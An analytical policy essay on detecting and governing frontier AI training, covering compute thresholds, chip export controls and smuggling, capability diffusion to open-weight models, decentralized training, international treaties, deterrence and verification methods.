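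Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning software. By April 2015, its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On one day that month, nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes, and some of them listed no location on their profiles. Anyone could build the library into a product its contributors had never heard of.

The law already has ways to deal with opaque systems and separately made parts. Courts have long divided blame among the makers of a car's components, and Scherer suggested that legislators could require companies to publish the code of systems they sell. Secrecy and distance are harder problems because officials can't question developers they don't know about.

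But Scherer also thought that large, visible organisations might end up doing the most important work. Big companies were already making most of the investment, and if computing power proved crucial, they and governments might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. Computing power has proved crucial for frontier models, so a regulator can look for the chips and electricity that training requires.

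### What a large training run needs

Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, that training makes use of 40% of this capacity, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, the total is about 45 megawatts (MW). The table is also based on an assumed price of $30,000 to buy a chip or $2 an hour to rent one.

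| Training compute | Chips | Power | Cost to buy the chips | Cost to rent them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | $1 billion | $140 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $100 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | $10 million | $1.4 million |

A private company would find it very hard to hide the largest of these runs. Few firms sell such chips, and a billion-dollar order would attract their attention. A supply of 45 MW, enough for more than 35,000 American homes, usually requires a substation and long negotiations with the electricity company. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the building needs large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Many engineers would also know about the project, and some would eventually change jobs.

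Satellites are much less useful at 10²⁵ FLOP, because an ordinary factory may also use 4.5 MW. The electricity company knows how much power the customer uses but not what it is for. Purchases and cloud accounts are better evidence, provided that sellers must verify their customers' identities. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips fit into about 40 servers in one room, and their power use and heat would not distinguish the building from a large supermarket. The regulator would have to rely on sales records, cloud accounts or whistleblowers.

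A developer can make a run less conspicuous by taking longer over it. Over a year instead of 90 days, the 10²⁶ run needs only about 7,900 chips and 11 MW, although rivals may have moved on by the time it finishes. Better chips also reduce the hardware needed, without the delay, so the amount of hardware that should attract attention will fall over time.

A search for large data centres would miss some dangerous systems. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. A single chip of the kind assumed here could do that in three days. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, but similar models might help someone design a biological weapon. Searching for large data centres can therefore help regulators find general-purpose frontier models, but they need other methods for small, specialised ones.

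### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability that only the largest developers have at first can later reach people whom nobody supervises. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in computing. Hardware converts the money into operations, at a rate described by the function f_h, and algorithms convert the operations into performance, as described by f_a. Performance is therefore

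p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips and algorithms improve, the same performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In their example, training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. These improvements also let a developer get better performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual all keep their budgets constant, and a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The large company reaches that level first, the medium-sized company later and the individual last. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has developed further abilities that nobody else has.

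The leaders' advantage may be larger in practice, because they have increased their budgets faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret. It shrinks on tasks where performance can only improve so far. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task brings little benefit and smaller developers can catch up.

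Supervising a few large developers can therefore give the public some warning of a new danger, with time for officials to study it and prepare defences before it spreads. But the warning starts only when somebody notices the dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer that tests badly may release a dangerous model without knowing what it can do, and outsiders may find out first.

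### How long the warning lasts

The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones is a useful measure of this period, because once a capability appears in an open-weight model, anyone can download that model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate it made was three months. Both estimates used an index that combines many tests.

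The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested a wider range of abilities and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

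The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, intentionally or not, which would make those models look better than they are. But researchers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their private questions secret, and mistakes by those companies may make the models look worse than they are. A regulator would be prudent to plan for a gap of about four months and not rely on a longer one.

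That gives a public body very little time. On Epoch AI's estimate, comparable open-weight models could have appeared by the time the European Commission had answers to its questions about the summer's breaches. Regulators get more warning if the developer uses the model internally for some months before release and tells them when that use begins, which is another reason for rules to cover internal use.

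Four months of warning would be enough for some defences. Suppose that every two months, half of the computers still vulnerable to a newly discovered attack are patched. A quarter would remain vulnerable after four months and about 6% after eight, so doubling the warning period would leave attackers with a quarter as many targets.

Epoch AI's figures also show how little hardware it can take to train a near-frontier model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Under the assumptions above, the Kimi run needs about 1,900 chips and 2.6 MW, while the GPT-5 run needs about 21,000 chips and 30 MW. A developer following the leaders can therefore get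 close to them with a run that is below the EU's compute threshold and that satellites would probably miss.

Another developer with 1,900 chips might not be able to do the same. Moonshot has skilled researchers, and the figure leaves out failed experiments and whatever the company learned from stronger models that others had paid to develop. Someone working in isolation would probably need much more computing power, or several more years.

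### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without training one themselves. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. One server with eight large chips can run such a model. A government that searched for training runs would not find these users, because the training took place earlier and somewhere else.

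Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can only ask them to delete their copies, and criminals have no reason to comply. Websites can remove the file, but anyone who already has it can pass it on.

Open-weight models also have considerable benefits. Independent researchers can study them closely, small companies can adapt them without depending on a frontier developer, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' records elsewhere. Current open-weight models may also be less dangerous than their overall scores suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model performed significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks. Testing each model before publication therefore makes more sense than a general ban on publication. Because somebody will remove the safeguards, the tests should include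 attempts to do so.

Stealing a model can have the same effect as publishing it. If a foreign intelligence service or criminal group steals a frontier model, the warning period for that model ends at once, at least with respect to the thief. Rules on protecting weights are therefore part of controlling the spread of capabilities, even though they apply only to known developers. The United States briefly had an export control on the weights of the most advanced models but never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the chip rule of November 2026 removed it.

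### What chip controls have achieved

The best evidence on whether governments can track AI hardware comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The controls are meant to limit the abilities of a military rival, but a safety regulator looking for hidden training would have to solve many of the same problems.

The supply chain should make this task unusually easy. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. Three companies supply nearly all of the fast memory the chips need. An inspector at any of these points could count chips before they reached thousands of customers. This advantage will weaken as China builds its own industry, which already produces Huawei's Ascend chips.

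Despite this, large numbers of chips have probably reached China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips entered China in three months of 2025 despite the controls. Both figures rely on indirect evidence, such as sellers' advertisements and contracts.

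Even the lowest estimate in the range is large. In principle, 10,000 chips could do three training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same time, and 140,000 could do four of 10²⁶. These are upper limits, because smuggled chips probably end up with many different buyers and some are slower than the calculation assumes. But a system that loses 10,000 chips a year cannot guarantee that nobody is training a model of Kimi K2.5's size.

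China could also obtain chips through legal sales. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about six times the median smuggling estimate for 2024. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

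### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains why US export rules long did not cover this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces them, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sent the customer no chips, software or technology.

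BIS changed its position with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share work count together. A data centre that later begins to serve such customers needs permission even for chips it already has. It must also check who owns its customers, and a supplier should treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

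The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this for each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

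Under the earlier assumptions, a customer with 750 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and complete a run like Kimi K2.5's in a little over seven months. The rule therefore makes it very hard to rent enough chips for a frontier run, but a patient customer could stay below the limit and still train a fairly capable model. The customer might also try to rent from several unconnected data centres, but combining them for one training run would probably make them count as linked under the rule.

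The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia's plan is closer to what a safety regulator needs, because BIS's limit on remote access depends on who owns the customer, not on what the customer trains. A reckless developer in an unrestricted country could rent any number of chips without triggering that limit.

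It is too early to tell whether the rule works. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge applications case by case. Courts may also question whether BIS has the authority to make the rule, since it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress could settle the question by passing the bill.

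### The Megaspeed case

The US blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, over suspicions that Nvidia chips were being diverted. The company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of a server, that would be about 115,000 chips, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

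US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Companies on that list need a licence to receive American exports, which officials normally refuse. Megaspeed says it obeys US export law. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is also on the list, denies that the subsidiary diverted any chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

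This project was hardly hidden, since Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The government still took about two years to act, six times as long as the warning period Epoch AI estimated. Part of the delay may have been political. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and that it acted after criticism from lawmakers and administration officials. Even if a regulator could track every chip, it would still need the independence to act on what it found.

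Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the listing will have almost no effect, because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan and the department left out a designation that extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If that is right, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

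### Chips that report their location

Buyers can move AI chips after customs officers have inspected the shipment. The Chip Security Act, which some members of Congress want to attach to the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues.

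One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of the server. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

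A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a cheap device in the right city. The check also shows only the chip's approximate position, so it can't detect a move to another building nearby. And a chip can stay where it should be while a customer abroad uses it for a forbidden run, so location checks have to go together with checks on cloud customers.

Nvidia has opposed building remote shutdown switches into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Reporting a chip's location is less risky because it does not require giving anyone control of the chip, but it may still put off foreign buyers who do not want another government to know where their hardware is. The more serious limitation for a safety regulator is that millions of existing chips were not designed for such checks, and updating their software would depend on the owners' cooperation.

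### Training across many sites

A developer could also split a large training run across small sites. At 320 chips per site, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 100 sites, each using less than half a megawatt. Searching satellite images or electricity bills would not find sites this small.

The main technical obstacle to spreading training across sites is communication. In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, which may take only seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a full set of adjustments is 144 gigabytes, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 19 minutes. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before sharing the result, and they compress what the sites send. Hundredfold compression cuts the transfer to about 12 seconds, so the chips spend most of their time working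 instead of waiting.

These methods already work at a modest scale. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B (2026), one of the largest such runs so far, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be roughly 200 times larger.

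Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the computing used in these internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year but was only about a thousandth of what frontier runs used. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in about five years. Closing it would require loosely organised groups to assemble as much hardware as the world's richest companies, so the growth will probably slow well before then.

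Large companies may divide their training for a different reason, because no single place can supply enough electricity. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run across about two dozen sites. Each would use around 400 MW, so a regulator could easily find them all, and the rules would only need to count their combined computing.

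Splitting a secret run across sites also creates new ways to discover it. The developer still has to obtain 32,000 chips, and it needs people at every site. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per month of being noticed by an official. Over three months, the chance would be about 3% for a single site. With 100 independent sites, the chance that officials notice at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. They would then have to recognise that the site was part of a larger network, which would be difficult if its operators knew little about the other sites.

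### How much surveillance is worthwhile

To find every dangerous project, a government would have to watch much more than large data centres. Nick Bostrom considered what might justify this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, most of them beneficial or a mix of good and harm. A black ball is an invention that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, Bostrom imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make with just glass, metal and an electric current. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

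Bostrom concluded that if a technology let almost anyone destroy civilisation, ordinary policing would not be enough, and survival might require extremely effective policing and some form of global governance. One of his examples is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He recognised that such a system could make tyranny much worse, and he didn't claim that the world should build it now.

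Nobody has shown that AI is such a technology. Even if it might become one, surveillance of small projects would produce many false alarms, as searches for rare events among many ordinary ones always do. As an invented example, suppose that a country has 50,000 buildings that use as much power as a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and five of them contain secret training projects. A detector that catches 90% of the projects and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings would flag four or five projects along with about 1,000 hospitals, offices and factories. If only 500 buildings used enough power for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms, which inspectors could investigate in a few weeks.

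Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse and accidents. They expect restricting the spread of AI to become harder and more intrusive as training gets cheaper. Such restrictions also concentrate the technology in a few companies, so a single failure or theft can affect everyone. Defences closer to the point of harm often work better. An email provider can block a fraudulent message whether or not AI wrote it, and fixing a software flaw stops every attacker who would have exploited it.

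This is a convincing case against relying on secrecy and scarcity alone, especially when near-frontier models can be downloaded within months. Resilience also protects against developers the regulator never finds, but it works only if defenders can keep up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less optimistic about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one.

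Governments can build resilience and still do some monitoring. Requiring chip makers to report large sales, and cloud companies to identify customers who rent thousands of chips, would affect few businesses and reveal most attempts to train a frontier model. Monitoring everyone who owns a few hundred chips would be far more expensive and intrusive, and would still miss an AlphaFold-sized project run on a single chip. For biological risks, a government would do better to monitor the companies that make DNA to order, since someone who has designed a pathogen on a computer still has to obtain the physical material.

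## Bringing other countries in

Checks on chip sales, cloud customers and DNA orders apply in only one country unless other governments adopt them too. Developers may also move to a country with weaker rules, and rivals may speed up when one country slows down. But companies that want to sell in a large market may end up following its rules everywhere.

### Flight from strict rules

A developer can escape a national rule by training abroad, by no longer selling in that country, or by moving the whole company. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to sales, so a company that trains its models in Texas and sells them in Paris must still comply. A law that licensed only training would be easier to avoid. A developer could train a trillion-parameter model abroad and send its 500 gigabytes home in a little over an hour on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A training licence therefore has to cover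 imported models too.

Giving up a market costs much more. The imaginary developer has $30 billion in revenue, a fifth of it from the EU. If half of that fifth is left after the cost of serving customers there, leaving the EU would cost the developer $3 billion a year. That is 150 times the $20 million assumed earlier for disclosure and audits, so such duties are unlikely to drive it out, though a rule that kept its best model off the market for a year might.

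Europeans have had to wait for some AI products. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and added the EU two months later. Anthropic offered its Claude website to Americans and Britons in July 2023 but to EU residents only in May 2024. Meta's 2024 licence for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 repeated the exclusion. Meta said the reason was that European regulation was unpredictable.

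All these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and privacy law was probably a bigger concern. They show that European law can deprive Europeans of access to a model, but they are weak evidence about the effects of safety rules. They were also decisions about where to sell products, and there is no clear evidence that a frontier developer has moved its training or headquarters abroad to escape a safety law. Such avoidance may be hard to see, however, because an entrepreneur who founds a company in Singapore instead of Berlin leaves no record of the choice.

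### When one country slows down

A pause gives rivals time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so they had no motive to exaggerate how quickly a national pause would fail.

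It is harder to say whether rivals would also speed up. The race models suggest that a close race encourages risk-taking, but followers who rely on copying the leader might slow down if the leader produced nothing new to copy. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Some influential Chinese experts do not want to slow AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong, they rejected the calls for caution that Altman and Amodei had published on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else, though he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards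 and mandatory incident reports.

Advisers do not make policy, but their views suggest that China would not pause AI development if the United States did, though it might accept common rules on incidents. Fear of losing a race is therefore a good argument against a long national pause, but it matters much less for reports and audits, which take little of a developer's time.

### The pull of a large market

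Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examine how EU rules spread. In a de facto Brussels Effect, companies change the products they sell outside the EU to follow EU rules. In a de jure effect, other governments adopt similar laws. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2018 privacy law, had both effects, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to have both.

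The de facto effect depends on several conditions. The market has to be large enough that companies will not abandon it, and its rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere. The regulator needs the expertise and powers to enforce the rules. Buyers and sellers must not be able to move easily out of its reach. Finally, making a separate version for Europe has to cost more than selling the European version everywhere.

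The AI Act's duties differ in how well they meet that last condition. A company can show a "this is a chatbot" label only to Europeans at almost no cost. Training a frontier model twice would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so rules on training data or on security during training are likely to affect the version sold worldwide. Safety tests also spread easily, because a company that has tested a model for EU regulators already has the results for everyone else. But the effect does not extend to military models or models never sold in Europe.

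The record since 2022 supports a modest version of the forecast. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and, like the EU's, places extra duties on high-impact uses. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar risk levels. However, South Korea took its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations from American practice and postponed its fines for at least a year. It is also hard to credit the EU with the safety plans that developers apply worldwide, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, before the EU's Act became law.

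### Ways to bind a state

Where the market's pull is too weak, governments have to deal with each other directly. The main proposals differ in what would hold a state to its word:

| Route | What binds the state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching national rules | Its own law | It can repeal the law or fail to enforce it |
| Certification backed by trade limits | Loss of exports and chips | The largest economies are hard to exclude |
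| Treaty triggered by expert concern | A duty to restrict research once experts find cause | States may dispute the finding |
| Treaty with a compute limit | Inspection, sanctions and possibly force | It needs a level of trust and intrusion that rivals have not accepted |
| Threat of sabotage | Fear of losing the project | A mistake could start a war |

Countries can adopt matching rules without a treaty. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, so both China and the West already have laws to build on. Governments could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident and accepting each other's test results. But no outsider would check whether a government enforced its own law.

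In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed standards and was enforcing them. Members would not import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries AI chips. International bodies already audit how states supervise airlines, ships and banks. The United States also stops airlines from adding routes if their home country fails a US safety assessment.

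The pressure to join grows as more countries do. If a country saves $1 billion a year by ignoring the standards and earns $10 billion a year from exporting goods that members could refuse, joining pays once members buy more than a tenth of those exports. The scheme would work less well against the United States or China, since few members could afford to stop trading with either. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had designed a car part with help from an uncertified model.

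The treaty triggered by expert concern, proposed in Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), would let states sign before they agree on how dangerous the technology is. The difficulty is deciding who appoints the experts. If every major power had to accept a finding, any of them could block it, and if a majority could impose one, the major powers might not join. The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals partly solves this. Once it covers a chemical, a two-thirds vote can speed up the phase-out, and the change binds every member without new ratification.

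### A treaty with a compute limit

MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It has these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring; approved methods only |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
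| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site | Forbidden |

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could do another training run as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone breaking the rules with one such cluster could therefore train a small unapproved model, but would need years to train a forbidden one.

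Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence and short-notice inspections. They would register new chips as factories made them, then move large groups of chips into monitored sites. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to those sites, because chips cannot yet reliably report how they are used.

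If research continued, better methods would make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues assume, as described earlier, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To hold ability constant, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to a single chip after about two and a half years, since 3²·⁵ is roughly 16. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI. Its supporters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restriction is still the hardest part to defend in a free society, since inspectors would have to interview scientists about their ideas.

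The United States and China would form the first executive council, and both would have to agree to its decisions. This would make joining safer for each, but it would apparently let either of them block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Both would then rely instead on their own intelligence agencies. If a country broke the limits or stayed outside, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means.

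Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that a race would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They concede that governments do not yet want such an agreement and suggest starting with smaller confidence-building measures. Anyone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, or who expects AI systems to help solve the safety problem soon, has reason to reject decades of restriction.

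### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that rival states will not trust each other. It argues that no major power would let another gain a decisive advantage through AI. A state that saw a rival close to doing so could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither should try to dominate. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and recommends that states make their threats clear and build data centres far from cities.

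Suppose a rival would notice a project in time with probability q and could then stop it with probability s. The state gains V if the project succeeds and loses C if sabotage destroys it, so deterrence works when

q × s × C > (1 − q × s) × V.

If q is 0.6 and s is 0.7, C must be about 1.4 times V for the threat to deter. A wrecked data centre is a small loss compared with lasting military superiority, so the threat deters only if sabotage is very likely to succeed or the state also fears a war.

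Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that states could agree on which developments justified an attack, or that an attack would do more than delay a project spread over many sites. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a rival that waited for AI systems to begin improving themselves might act too late, so states would need to threaten to respond to earlier and more visible steps.

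Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked before without precise limits, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. That may be true, but it supports agreeing on inspections more than relying on threats, because a government that can verify what a rival's data centre is doing is less likely to bomb it by mistake.

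### Verification step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm both that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that the state has no large-scale undeclared computing. The working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would be far harder to verify.

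**Declaring chips and sites.** Each state lists its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and visit the sites to read serial numbers. This needs no new technology, but the check is only as complete as the sales records. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

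In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described the original scheme for checking what chips had computed. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint, or hash, of the model weights it was processing. This short number changes completely if the weights change and does not reveal them. The developer would keep a record of its training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared training run had produced each one.

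The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 chips for 90 days. In a country with a million chips, that is 0.32% of the total, and sampling about 720 chips gives a 90% chance of detecting the run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chance requires sampling about 7,200.

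A dishonest developer might invent a training record that fits the fingerprints. Inspectors would therefore repeat random segments of the training and check whether each led to the next saved version of the model. If 5% of the segments were false, repeating 60 would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would repeat the segments on a small cluster that both sides had examined and guarded, and would learn only whether each segment matched. They could run safety tests on the model in the same way.

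The declared work then has to match the chips' total computation. Ten thousand chips can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ useful operations in 90 days. If the declared work accounts for 2.6 × 10²⁵, the developer has to explain the remaining 5 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would estimate the total from instruments such as power meters, and at a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations over the same period.

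**Searching for undeclared sites.** Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales help to find hidden sites, with the limits described earlier. Baker and colleagues also list whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If a secret project has 300 staff and each has a 0.5% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 78% a year. That figure assumes the chances are independent, which they are not in a police state. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, and Western governments learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

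The methods that need the least preparation depend on people:

| Method | Readiness | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now | Whether insiders talk, and whether both sides accept the evidence |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Needs development; could be added to existing chips | Whether the traffic proves that only the declared work took place |
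| Power meters and repeated calculations | Needs development; could be added to existing chips | Whether a developer can forge work that passes the check |
| Security features inside chips | Some on sale, but not secure enough against a state | Whether rivals would trust the manufacturer |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but warn that determined states could probably evade the technical methods until research advances considerably. Features inside chips would take longest, because manufacturers must design secure versions and owners must then replace insecure ones.

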